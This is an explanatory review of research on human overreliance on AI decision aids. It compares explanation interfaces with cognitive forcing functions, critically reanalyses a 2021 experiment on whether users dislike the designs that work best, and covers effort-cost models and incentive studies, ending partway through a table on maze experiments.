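# Why users prefer AI explanations to designs that make them think harder

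## Explanation interfaces, forcing functions and how both are judged

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system recommends an answer and a person, the reviewer, makes the final decision. Banks use this for loans and hospitals use it for diagnoses. Many designers show the reviewer the recommendation immediately, along with the reasons for it. Others add a delay or a task so that the reviewer has to think about the case before using the recommendation.

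A loan officer might open an application for a $20,000 loan and see that an AI system recommends approving it for three reasons: six years of steady income, few other debts and no missed payments. The last page of the applicant's file is a letter from their employer giving them notice. The system did not use the letter, and its recommendation is wrong. But the three reasons are true, and an officer who reads nothing else will probably click "approve".

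Now suppose the bank keeps the same AI and the same three reasons but has the officer decide before seeing them. The screen first shows only the file, and the officer has to enter a decision. Reading to the end, the officer may find the letter and enter "refuse". The screen then shows the AI's "approve" with its reasons, and the officer can keep the first answer or change it.

The first screen is an explanation interface, which shows the recommendation and its reasons immediately and asks nothing more of the reviewer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which compared the two kinds of design in an experiment, calls it "simple explainable AI". Some versions also show the system's confidence as a number. The reasons are meant to let the reviewer catch a recommendation that rests on bad grounds. This works only if the reviewer examines the reasons afresh for each case,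 and designers have mostly assumed that people do.

The second screen is a cognitive forcing function (or "forcing function"), a step at the moment of decision that interrupts quick, habitual judgement and prompts analysis. Buçinca and colleagues built three, each based on slightly different reasoning.

- In the "update" design the reviewer answers first, as the loan officer did. If the AI then disagrees, the reviewer should be curious about why.
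- In the "wait" design the recommendation arrives after a delay. The reviewer has time to form a hypothesis, and can check the explanation against it.
- In the "on demand" design the recommendation stays hidden until the reviewer clicks for it. Someone who has asked for advice may read it with more care, and unrequested advice that contradicts a person's first idea can provoke resistance.

All three designs keep the explanation but differ in what else the reviewer has to do. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also mentions stricter designs that make users consider alternatives or give reasons for accepting or rejecting a suggestion.

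Forcing functions are a type of friction, which is designers' term for any step, delay or limit they add on purpose to change how a person uses AI output. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists examples that don't involve recommendations, such as programming tools that require users to explain or predict what AI-written code does, and writing tools that make short prompts slower to submit.

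### Where forcing functions come from

The term reached AI design from medicine. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), the physician Pat Croskerry argued that thinking errors underlie most diagnostic errors in the emergency department, and that doctors can prevent many of them by monitoring their own reasoning (metacognition). He described strategies at three levels (universal, generic and specific), with the specific ones aimed at known pitfalls. *Delayed diagnosis of selected thoracic and mediastinal conditions in young adults* gives an example in which a patient on asthma treatment fails to improve. The forcing strategy is to stop and ask whether the patient has asthma at all before taking the natural next step of adding another drug.

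Doctors call such a stop a diagnostic time-out. *Managing Interruptions to Improve Diagnostic Decision-Making* describes one technique for using it, in which the doctor imagines a future where the current diagnosis has proved wrong. Checklists, which were standard in aviation before medicine adopted them, serve a similar purpose. Ely, Graber and Croskerry proposed three types for diagnosis in 2011. *Checklists to reduce diagnostic errors*, a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes them as a general list that prompts doctors to improve how they think, a list of candidate diagnoses to keep doctors from overlooking any, and a list of common pitfalls and forcing functions for particular diseases.

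Forcing functions vary widely in strength. The strongest example in *Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) is removing concentrated potassium solutions from hospital wards, which makes a certain error impossible. Explicit if-then rules are weaker, and mere encouragement is weakest. The paper's list of forcing functions includes ruling out the worst case first and "consider the opposite", in which the doctor looks for evidence against a first impression. Under workplace strategies, the paper also describes two practices that closely resemble the loan officer's second screen: some emergency physicians leave the nurse's notes unread until they have assessed the patient, and some clinicians discourage colleagues from telling them a diagnosis before they have formed their own.

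Cognitive forcing became compulsory when it moved from medicine to software. Croskerry and colleagues use the term "cognitive forcing strategy" only for a rule that clinicians internalise and apply deliberately. The doctor decides to pause, whereas a loan officer must pause on every application, doubtful or obvious, because the bank built the pause into the screen.

### Two kinds of thinking

Both the medical strategies and their AI versions are based on dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two types. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* applies the theory to diagnosis. Type 1 thinking (also "System 1") is fast, effortless and largely unconscious, and works by recognising patterns. Type 2 thinking ("System 2") is slow, effortful and consciously controlled, and follows rules. A doctor forms a first hunch through Type 1 thinking and needs Type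 2 to check it.

Buçinca and colleagues argue that people avoid the effort of checking each explanation. Instead of reading, reviewers rely on a general rule about the system, such as "it is usually right". They then take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, whatever the explanation contains. On this account, better-written explanations will not help much until something interrupts the habit. Buçinca and colleagues also note that experts depend on pattern recognition and that good decisions need both fast and slow thinking, so they do not treat fast thinking as a defect.

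This account leaves out missing knowledge, which contributes to diagnostic failure about as much as biased thinking does, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning. The review disputes the common view that shortcuts cause most diagnostic errors and that slower thinking would prevent them. A pause gives people time to use what they know, but it doesn't supply knowledge they lack. If the loan officer had found the letter but misunderstood its notice period, entering an answer first would not have helped.

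### Scoring reliance

To judge either design, researchers need cases with known answers, so they can tell whether the AI's recommendation is right. Overreliance is accepting a wrong recommendation, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. The simplest scores are the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer accepts and the share of right ones that the reviewer rejects.

These scores don't distinguish between a reviewer whom the AI misled and one who held the same wrong answer from the start. Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed a finer method in 2023, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) explains and uses. The reviewer answers alone, sees the AI's recommendation and answers again. The method counts only cases in which the first answer and the recommendation differ and one of them is right, which leaves four possible outcomes.

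Suppose two loan officers each approve or refuse the same 100 past applications. The AI is right on 80. Each officer's first answer matches the AI's on 70 applications (both are right on 60 and wrong on 10), and neither officer changes those answers. The invented counts below cover the other 30.

| First answer | AI | Final answer | Outcome | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Changed | Correct AI reliance | 18 | 12 |
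| Wrong | Right | Kept | Incorrect self-reliance | 2 | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Kept | Correct self-reliance | 2 | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Changed | Incorrect AI reliance | 8 | 2 |

Researchers build two ratios on these outcomes; *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas. With two answer options they reduce to this:

- Relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)
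- Relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + incorrect AI reliance)

A perfect reviewer scores 1 on both. Officer A scores 18/20, or 0.9, on the first and 2/10, or 0.2, on the second. Officer B scores 0.6 and 0.8.

Both officers have the same overall accuracy, with 60 + 18 + 2 = 80 right answers for Officer A and 60 + 12 + 8 = 80 for Officer B. A bank that tracked only accuracy would see no difference between them, although A gave up a correct answer for a wrong recommendation eight times and B only twice. B did better when the AI was wrong but worse when it was right, and the two differences cancel out. Accuracy also counts both kinds of mistake equally, though a defaulted loan may cost a bank far more than turning away a good customer. The problem grows as the AI improves, because a reviewer who accepts every recommendation from a system that is right 95 times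 in 100 scores 95 per cent without catching any errors.

How often the reviewer follows the AI is no better a guide to accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which the AI is right in two-thirds of cases and the reviewer follows it in two-thirds of cases. Final accuracy is 100 per cent if the reviewer rejects only wrong recommendations, but 33.3 per cent if the reviewer rejects only right ones.

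The four outcomes leave 70 of the 100 applications unscored, because when the reviewer's first answer matches the AI's, nobody can tell whether the reviewer relied on the AI or on their own judgement. Studies therefore report different figures under the same name. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of measurement methods, compares three scoring schemes. When the first answer, the AI and the final answer are all wrong, the traditional scheme counts the case as overreliance, but the Schemmer scheme does not count it. Officer A therefore over-relied on the AI in 18 of 20 error cases under the traditional scheme and in 8 of 10 under the Schemmer scheme.

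A more awkward limit is that the method needs a first answer from the user, and asking for one is itself a forcing function. An explanation interface shows the AI's recommendation immediately, so users give no first answer, and a researcher who asks for one turns the interface into the "update" design. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed collected answers in two or more steps. To compare the two designs fairly, researchers have to use the simpler measure of how often users accept the AI's recommendation when it is wrong, ideally compared with how other people do on the same cases without AI.

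*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) objects to scoring each case as appropriate or not. It argues that the usual definition lacks statistical grounding, and that researchers should separate how often people follow the AI from how well they can tell good advice from bad. In the loan example, the officers' first answers are right 70 times in 100 and the AI is right 80 times. An officer who lacks the information to tell which recommendations are wrong does best by accepting all of them, and more caution would only lower the score. The usual definition would still record 20 failures.

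### What users' ratings measure

Researchers usually also ask people what they thought of the system, commonly with Likert items, which are statements that people rate on a scale of agreement. Buçinca and colleagues used four after each block of questions, rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The preference item was "I would like to use this system frequently", the mental demand item was "I found this task difficult", and the complexity item was "The system was complex". The trust item was about the AI's suggestions.

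Some studies also measure intended reliance, or how willing people say they are to rely on the system for later decisions. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) measures this separately from whether people actually accept individual recommendations.

Many researchers measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), developed in the 1980s. People rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. In the full version they also compare the six in pairs, and the researcher uses these comparisons to weight the ratings and combine them into one score. The performance scale can mislead readers because it records only how successful people believe they were.

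None of these instruments measures decision quality, because none of them compares users' answers with the correct ones. Officer A does not know about the eight good answers lost to wrong recommendations, and could honestly report that the system was pleasant and trustworthy. Raees and Papangelis note that people may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, and may rely on one they distrust because they have to. A high difficulty rating is also ambiguous, because it can come from a confusing screen or from real work on the case. Ratings also cover a whole session, whereas overreliance happens in single decisions. Ratings might still predict performance, but only performance data can show whether they do.

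Another questionnaire, Need for Cognition, is about the reviewer rather than the system. It measures how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, which psychologists treat as a stable personality trait that describes motivation rather than ability. According to Buçinca and colleagues, people who score high seek out more information and process it more deeply, while people who score low more often rely on surface cues such as the authority of a source. A loan officer who likes working cases out may hardly mind entering an answer first, while a colleague may find the same step a chore. The researchers included a four-item version to check whether forcing functions help some reviewers more than others.

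## The 2021 experiment that reported the trade-off

The idea that users like forcing functions least where they work best comes from Buçinca and colleagues, who tested their three designs online with 199 people. They write in their abstract that people gave "the least favorable subjective ratings" to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. They have fairly good evidence that forcing reduces overreliance, but their evidence about ratings is weaker than the abstract suggests. On average, people rated the two kinds of design almost the same, and the evidence for the trade-off consists of correlations that differences between people could explain.

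### The task

Participants looked at a picture of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. They chose which ingredient to remove from a list of about ten, and its replacement from another list of about ten. Someone guessing would get the first choice right about 10% of the time and both right about 1%. The researchers chose nutrition because ordinary people can do the task, whereas judges and doctors are hard and expensive to recruit.

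To score the second choice, the researchers found the ten ingredients most similar in flavour to each original ingredient. They measured similarity as the number of flavour molecules two ingredients share divided by the number found in either. They then ranked the ten on flavour similarity and carbohydrate reduction together, and counted only the top one as correct. A participant could therefore make a sensible swap and still be marked wrong, so the first choice (finding the carbohydrate source) is the more informative measure.

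The researchers used a simulated AI so that they could control its mistakes, and set it to be right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and recommended replacing the ingredient with the next most. On a plate of rice, chicken and broccoli, for instance, it might miss the rice and recommend replacing the broccoli. The explanation listed the ingredients the system had recognised, along with four suggested replacements and estimates of their flavour similarity and carbohydrate reduction. The estimates would not reveal the mistake, but anyone who compared the ingredient list with the picture could see that the rice was missing.

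The experiment compared six designs. One had no AI. Two were explanation interfaces, one of which also displayed the system's confidence when it was uncertain. The other three were the forcing functions: "on demand", "update" and "wait", which had a 30-second delay.

Each participant answered two blocks of 13 questions and used a different design in each block. The first question in each block was for practice, and the AI was wrong on three of the remaining 12. The session took about 15 minutes and paid $2.50, with a $3 bonus for the best performer in each batch of recruits.

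Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 US adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They dropped 49 people, almost a fifth, who had chosen ingredients that weren't on the plate in more than 55% of questions, so the results describe people who were paying at least some attention. They also dropped 12 others who had seen only exploratory designs that the paper leaves out.

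### Decisions

The figures below are averages that the researchers adjusted for differences between participants. A "complete answer" means finding the carbohydrate source and choosing the top-ranked replacement.

| Measure | No AI | Explanation interfaces | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the source, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the source, error cases | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient, error cases | n/a | 64% | 48% |
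| Chose another wrong ingredient, error cases | n/a | 27% | 26% |
| Complete answer, all cases | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Complete answer, error cases | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Wrong recommendations made people much less accurate. When the AI was wrong, people with an explanation interface found the source in 8% of cases, compared with about half for people working alone. Forcing functions raised the figure to 27%, recovering a little under half of the loss. That increase is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large.

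Overreliance on the AI's choice of ingredient fell from 64% to 48%, while the share of other wrong answers hardly changed. So when forcing stopped people from accepting the AI's wrong ingredient, they mostly found the right one. For the complete answer, overreliance went from 30% to 26%, which was not a significant difference.

Some of the 64% would have been wrong anyway, since people without AI missed the source in about half of these cases. This problem affects both kinds of design, so the comparison between them still holds.

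Over all cases, the two kinds of design did equally well, although the researchers had predicted that forcing would improve overall performance. Forcing helped when the AI was wrong but not overall, which implies that it did some harm when the AI was right. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. Participants did better with either kind of design than alone, but they scored well below the 75% they would have achieved by accepting every recommendation.

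The three forcing functions did not differ significantly from one another on any measure, and neither did the two explanation interfaces. The abstract's phrase about the designs that reduced overreliance "the most" must therefore refer to forcing functions as a group. The lack of significant differences may only reflect the size of the experiment. Buçinca and colleagues analysed 663 decisions on error cases with AI help, which at three per block makes 221 blocks, or about 44 for each of the five AI designs. With so few, a fairly large difference between "wait" and "update" could go unnoticed.

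It is also unclear why forcing worked. The results are consistent with people reading the explanations more carefully, as Buçinca and colleagues intended, but also with people relying on the AI less and using the explanations no better. In the "on demand" design, a participant who never clicked the button was effectively working without AI. In the "update" design, a participant could enter an answer and keep it, ignoring what came next. Either behaviour would push the results towards the 49% that people managed alone, even if nobody read an explanation more closely.

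### Ratings

The average ratings, on the five-point scale, look quite different from what the abstract would lead a reader to expect.

| Rating | No AI | Explanation interfaces | Forcing functions | Significant difference between the two AI columns? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 | No |
| Trust | n/a | 3.91 | 3.72 | No |
| Difficulty of the task | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 | No |
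| Complexity of the system | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 | Yes |

People found forcing functions more complex, which is unsurprising since they add a step, but did not find the task any harder. They liked and trusted forcing functions slightly less on average, but neither difference was significant.

This doesn't prove that people liked the two equally. The reported statistics are compatible with a true gap in trust of anywhere from about zero to 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and a gap of 0.4 would matter. The experiment was also not well suited to detecting a preference. Each participant used two designs chosen at random from nine (the six above and three exploratory ones), so only about one in six would have tried both an explanation interface and a forcing function and been able to compare them.

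People clearly liked the design with no AI least, giving it the lowest preference rating and finding it the most difficult, but they did best with it on error cases. The table would support the abstract's claim well if that claim were about AI help in general.

Several later accounts overstate the ratings. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* describes the most effective designs as "frustrating, complex, or cumbersome" to users. The ratings support "complex", but none of the four statements asked about frustration. The same paper says the 2021 experiment made users consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong, which none of the three designs required. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) reports that participants disliked having to decide before seeing the recommendation, but the ratings for that design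 did not differ significantly from those for any other AI design of its kind.

Buçinca herself seems to have said that participants disliked the interventions, according to the journalist Chris Edwards in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (Communications of the ACM). But the interventions' average preference rating was 3.62, above the neutral midpoint of 3 and significantly above the rating for working without AI. "Perhaps liked slightly less" would be closer to the data. Participants may well have found the 30-second wait frustrating, but the researchers did not ask them about it.

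### The correlations behind the trade-off

The claim of a trade-off rests mainly on a separate analysis. Buçinca and Gajos had already worked with two other colleagues on *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), which tested whether trust and preference ratings predict how well people actually perform. In the 2021 experiment, the researchers predicted that the more acceptable people found an interface, the worse they would do when the AI was wrong. They then calculated correlations between ratings and performance. Buçinca and colleagues report these significant results:

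- On error cases, higher preference and trust went with worse performance, both in finding the source and in giving the complete answer. Higher difficulty ratings went with finding the source more often.
- On correct cases, higher difficulty and complexity ratings went with worse performance on both measures. Higher preference also went with finding the source less often.
- Higher trust went with accepting more of the AI's wrong ingredients, but not with accepting more of its right ones.

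The paper concludes from this that people did best on error cases "in conditions that they preferred and trusted the least". This is a claim about designs, and whether the correlations support it depends on which measures were correlated.

Participants gave each rating once per block, so each data point in the correlations is probably one person's block with one design, pairing a rating from 1 to 5 with a score on three error cases. The researchers may instead have averaged the scores for each design first, but that would leave only five or six data points, and so many significant correlations would be surprising with so few. If each point is one person's block, the correlations mix differences between designs with differences between people.

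Suppose ten loan officers use an explanation interface and ten use a forcing function. In each group, five sceptics rate the system 2 and catch two of three errors, while five trusting officers rate it 5 and catch none. Both designs have an average rating of 3.5, and their users catch one error in three. Across all 20 officers, the correlation between liking the system and catching errors is perfectly negative, but switching from one design to the other would change neither the average rating nor the share of errors the bank catches.

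The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much the designs could have contributed. When a sample consists of two groups, the part of a correlation that comes from the difference between them is approximately

share of group 1 × share of group 2 × gap in ratings × gap in performance,

with both gaps in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. Two of the five AI designs were explanation interfaces and three were forcing functions, so the shares are about 0.4 and 0.6. Buçinca and colleagues put the performance gap in finding the source at 0.66 standard deviations. The preference gap was 0.16 points, and the reported margins of error suggest a standard deviation of about one point. Multiplying the four numbers gives a correlation of about 0.025 in size (negative, because the better-performing group gave lower ratings). The same sum for trust gives 0.03.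 With 221 blocks, a correlation has to reach about 0.13 to be significant.

So the difference between explanation interfaces and forcing functions could account for only about a fifth of even the weakest significant correlation. It could account for none of the correlation with difficulty, because people rated the two kinds of design as equally difficult.

The group without AI may partly explain the correlations for preference and difficulty. People in this group liked the system least, found the task hardest and did best on error cases, so their blocks would strengthen both correlations if the researchers included them. That would be a real difference between designs, but it would come from whether people had an AI at all. It can't explain the results for trust, because people without an AI had none to rate.

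A more general explanation is that people differ. Someone inclined to trust computers will tend to accept more recommendations, miss more errors and give higher trust ratings, whichever screen they use. Even when the AI was right, people who liked the system more did worse at finding the source, which suggests that weaker performers simply gave higher ratings. If people had liked a design because it let them follow the AI without thinking, those who liked it more should have done better in these cases.

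Noticing the AI's mistakes may also have lowered participants' ratings. Participants gave the ratings at the end of each block, after seeing three wrong recommendations. Someone who noticed the AI miss the rice has good reason to disagree with "I trust this AI's suggestions", and perhaps little wish to use it again. Their low rating would be due to the AI's mistakes, not the extra step.

To separate these explanations, an analysis would have to compare people who used the same design, or compare each person's two blocks. Buçinca and colleagues used a model that accounts for individual differences to compare the designs, but the only method they describe for the correlations is a standard Pearson correlation, which doesn't account for those differences. The correlations are decent evidence that a person who likes an AI system may be missing its errors, but poor evidence that switching to a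 forcing function makes a system less popular.

### People who enjoy thinking

The best evidence for a trade-off between the designs themselves comes from one half of the participants. The researchers split people at the median Need for Cognition score and compared the designs within each half. They planned this analysis in advance because they worried that forcing functions would mainly help people who were already doing well.

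| Measure | High: explanation | High: forcing | Low: explanation | Low: forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the source, error cases | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Complete answer, error cases | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Preference | 3.75 | 3.44 | 3.73 | 3.86 |
| Trust | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| Difficulty | 2.50 | 2.70 | 3.27 | 2.96 |

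People with high Need for Cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking, did much better in general. With AI help of either kind, they found the source in 67% of all cases, against 44% for the half with low Need for Cognition. When the AI was wrong, forcing significantly improved the high group's choice of ingredient and complete answers, and significantly reduced the number of wrong recommendations they accepted. In the low group, only the improvement in finding the source was significant. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing benefits the high group most, and warn that it could widen the gap between the two groups.

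That conclusion is weakly supported, because a significant result in one group and not in the other doesn't show that the groups differ. The gains in finding the source were 21 and 17 percentage points, which is practically the same given the margins of error. The gains in complete answers were 9 and 3 points, a proportionally larger difference, but a rough calculation from the reported statistics suggests that it could also be due to chance. It is safer to say that forcing helped both groups find the source and that the high group may have gained more.

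With explanation interfaces, the low group showed less overreliance than the high group (50% against 77%) but caught about as few errors. People in the low group more often chose some other wrong ingredient, so their lower overreliance doesn't indicate better judgement.

The ratings went the opposite way from what one might expect. It was the high group that gave forcing functions significantly lower ratings for preference and trust. They also rated them as significantly more complex. The low group's ratings did not differ significantly, and they even liked forcing slightly more on average. (The averages for complexity in the high group are probably a copying slip. They are identical to those for the whole sample, and do not fit the group average of 2.65 that the researchers give elsewhere.)

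People who enjoy thinking did show the trade-off between the designs. Forcing helped them catch more errors, but they liked it less. The evidence is modest. The preference and trust results have p-values of 0.03 and 0.02, so chance alone would produce gaps that large two or three times in 100. The researchers ran eight such tests on ratings in the two groups, and with that many, one or two weak results can easily appear by chance. If the pattern is real, it counts against the simple explanation that people dislike forcing because they dislike thinking.

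### Limitations

Buçinca and colleagues say their main limitation is that they tested a single, low-stakes task. They expect the results to carry over to other settings because experts making critical decisions also rely on mental shortcuts. This is a reasonable argument about overreliance, but it gives little reason to expect the same ratings elsewhere. Agreeing that "I would like to use this system frequently" after 12 questions about meals is very different from agreeing after a month of loan applications.

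Later experiments give mixed support for the finding that such designs reduce overreliance. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors* adapted the "update" design to a writing task, in which people wrote their own response before seeing the AI's, and found that this did not reduce the harm from the AI's false statements. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested a different method, showing only part of the explanation. This reduced overreliance in both of its studies, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and one in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. The abstract of Buçinca's 2025 dissertation, *Worker-Centric AI for Decision Support*, still presents the 2021 reduction in overreliance as a main result but does not repeat the claim about ratings.

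The other limitation the researchers name is that users may resist forcing functions, which would make systems that use them less widely adopted. They suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. The worry is plausible, but the experiment did not measure adoption. The researchers assigned the designs at random, and participants who disliked theirs could not switch.

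## The view that users avoid mental effort

The simplest explanation for why users dislike friction is that it makes them think, and people avoid mental effort unless the result seems worth it. This explains well why people accept AI advice without checking it, but it is weaker at explaining which designs they like. In the 2021 experiment, people did not find the task harder with forcing functions, and those who liked forcing functions less were the ones who enjoy thinking.

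### Whether thinking feels unpleasant

Psychologists have assumed since the 1930s that when two routes lead to the same reward, people and animals take the one that requires less work. Clark Hull called this the "law of less work" in 1943. Most of the evidence concerned choices, but people can avoid an activity without finding it unpleasant. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) instead examined how mental effort feels.

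They combined 170 studies in which 4,670 people did 358 tasks, ranging from sorting sounds on a computer to flying a simulated fighter mission. Every study used the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire, so the researchers could compare its effort and frustration items across all the tasks. For effort, participants answered "How hard did you have to work to accomplish your level of performance?" For frustration, they rated how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they felt.

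On a scale of 0 to 100, each extra point of effort was associated with 0.85 extra points of frustration (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.96). If the same held for decision screens, a forcing function that raised average effort by 10 points would raise frustration by about 8.5 points.

The researchers tested 15 factors that might weaken the link, including education, work experience, feedback and how much control people had over the task. Only region made a significant difference, with a weaker but still clear link in studies from Asia than in those from Europe or North America. They did not test Need for Cognition directly but treated education as a rough sign of it, and education made no significant difference. In their view, people who play chess for fun enjoy it despite the effort.

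The finding is a correlation between the average ratings of different tasks, so something else could cause both effort and frustration. Failure is an obvious candidate, because people tend to fail more at hard tasks and failing is frustrating. The link held when David and colleagues checked ten other features of the tasks and participants, but those features did not include how well people did.

In *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026) also object that the effort item measures how difficult a task is rather than how intensely people think. They add that the studies may not have included thinking that people start for their own reasons, which theories of motivation predict will feel better the more effort people put into it.

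The first objection is more serious than the second, because someone struggling with a confusing screen could truthfully report working very hard even if they had barely thought about the decision. The second is weaker because a forcing function imposes thinking on users. If people enjoy only the thinking they choose to do, a bank that makes its loan officers think can still expect complaints.

### Why accepting advice can be reasonable

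If thinking is a burden, a reviewer who accepts advice without checking it may be making a sensible choice. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) sets this out in a simple model that builds on earlier work by Gagan Bansal and colleagues.

Suppose a loan officer earns a reward of 1 for a right decision and nothing for a wrong one. Working through a file costs the officer λ in time and effort, measured in the same units. The officer can do one of two things:

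- Accept the AI's recommendation, which earns P_AI on average, where P_AI is the probability that the AI is right.
- Decide alone, which earns P_H − λ on average, where P_H is the probability that the officer would be right.

The officer therefore does at least as well by accepting whenever P_AI ≥ P_H − λ. If thinking took no effort, the officer would accept only when the AI was at least as accurate as the officer. If it takes any effort, the officer also accepts when the AI is less accurate by up to λ.

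Suppose an officer would be right 80% of the time (P_H = 0.80), the AI is right 75% of the time (P_AI = 0.75), and the effort of deciding alone reduces its value by 0.10. Accepting the AI's answer is worth 0.75 and deciding alone is worth 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, so the officer should accept, despite being the better judge. Over 100 files, accepting leads to five more wrong decisions but saves effort that the officer values as much as ten right ones.

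Higher stakes change the answer. If a wrong decision also carries a penalty, the effort term becomes λ ÷ (reward + penalty). A penalty of 3 shrinks this term from 0.10 to 0.025. The AI would then have to be right at least 77.5% of the time to be worth relying on. It is not that accurate, so the officer should decide alone.

A decision that is reasonable for the officer may be bad for the bank, which bears most of the loss when a borrower defaults. Holstein and colleagues call this a misalignment of incentives. They stress that it can arise without bias or misunderstanding, even when the reviewer knows both probabilities exactly.

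The same sums show why a reasonable person might dislike friction. In the "update" design the officer has to answer before seeing the recommendation, so an officer who does this properly has spent the 0.10 either way. Accepting now earns 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65 and keeping the first answer earns 0.70, so the officer keeps it. The bank gets 80 right decisions in 100 instead of 75, while the officer's own payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.70. Better decisions and a less happy reviewer come from the same change. (An officer who types in a careless first answer can avoid most of the cost, and the bank then gains little.)

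The model's main weakness is that it allows only two choices. A real reviewer can also glance at the explanation, which takes less effort than deciding alone and may be enough to expose a mistake. In the 2021 experiment, the AI was right far more often than people working alone, so under the model they should have accepted every recommendation even if thinking took no effort. Effort affects the choice only if checking is also an option. Participants could have checked by comparing the ingredient list with the picture, but evidently they often didn't.

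### Paying people to decide for themselves

Holstein and colleagues propose correcting the misalignment with a bonus, θ, for people who decide alone and get the answer right. The bonus offsets the effort when θ = λ ÷ P_H. In the example, θ is 0.10 ÷ 0.80 = 0.125, which raises the value of deciding alone from 0.70 to 0.80.

They tested the idea by giving 180 people five minutes to label up to 30 distorted photographs, each with one of 16 categories. Each photograph came with the AI's label and a rough indication of its confidence. People could accept the label or "solve" the photograph themselves, in which case the label disappeared and they picked from all 16 categories.

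The researchers divided people into three equal groups. The first earned 6p for each right answer. The second earned 3p for each right answer and another 3p if they had solved it themselves. The third earned 3p for each right answer and another 6p if they had solved it themselves, but this bonus applied only to photographs where the AI's confidence was low. The maximum anyone could earn was the same in each group.

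| Measure | No bonus | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus only when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's label | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Right answers, all photographs | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right answers where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Right answers where the AI usually beats people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Solved it, but gave the AI's label | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
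| Photographs finished, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses sharply reduced how often people accepted the AI's label, whether it was right or wrong, as one would expect if people weigh effort against reward. Participants also rated the work as more mentally demanding with the targeted bonus.

The drop in acceptance overstates how much more people thought for themselves. Some chose "solve" and then entered the label the AI had just shown them, and a few admitted doing so for the money. Not every matching answer was copied, since people who really do solve more photographs will also agree with the AI more often. But the bonus on every photograph paid people for choosing "solve", whether or not they thought any harder.

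The paper reports that the targeted bonus significantly improved accuracy, but this is doubtful. The overall gain was one percentage point, or 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, a difference that small would ordinarily give a t-statistic of about 0.5, and significance requires roughly 2. The paper reports 5.04, probably because its weighting method treated the sample as far larger than it was. By the same rough check, the seven-point gain on photographs where people usually beat the AI could also be due to chance. The fall in acceptance is large enough to be significant under any reasonable method.

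The experiment also doesn't separate a dislike of thinking from a wish to save time. People had five minutes for 30 photographs, so time spent on one left less time to earn money on the others. They could have accepted labels for that reason, without minding the effort. Holstein and colleagues did not measure satisfaction, so nobody knows whether people enjoyed the work more or less when the bonus made them do more of it.

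### Making it easier to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested the idea more thoroughly in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, which reports five experiments with 731 people. They argue that earlier explanations failed to reduce overreliance because checking them took about as much work as doing the task. If so, designers could reduce overreliance by making explanations easier to check, without forcing users to think harder.

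Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The mazes were easy (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50). Some people saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its route, either highlighted on the maze or written out as "left, up, right" and so on. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced the route could catch the mistake.

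| Experiment | People | Comparison | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Highlighted route or answer only | No clear difference in easy or medium mazes; lower with the route in hard ones (1.74) |
| 2 | 340, half of them from experiment 1 | Highlighted or written route | Lower with the highlighted route in medium and hard mazes (1.63 in both) |
| 3 | 286, all but 31 from experiments 1 and 2 | Route that turns blue after crossing a wall, or other designs | Zero with the blue route, which 15 people saw |
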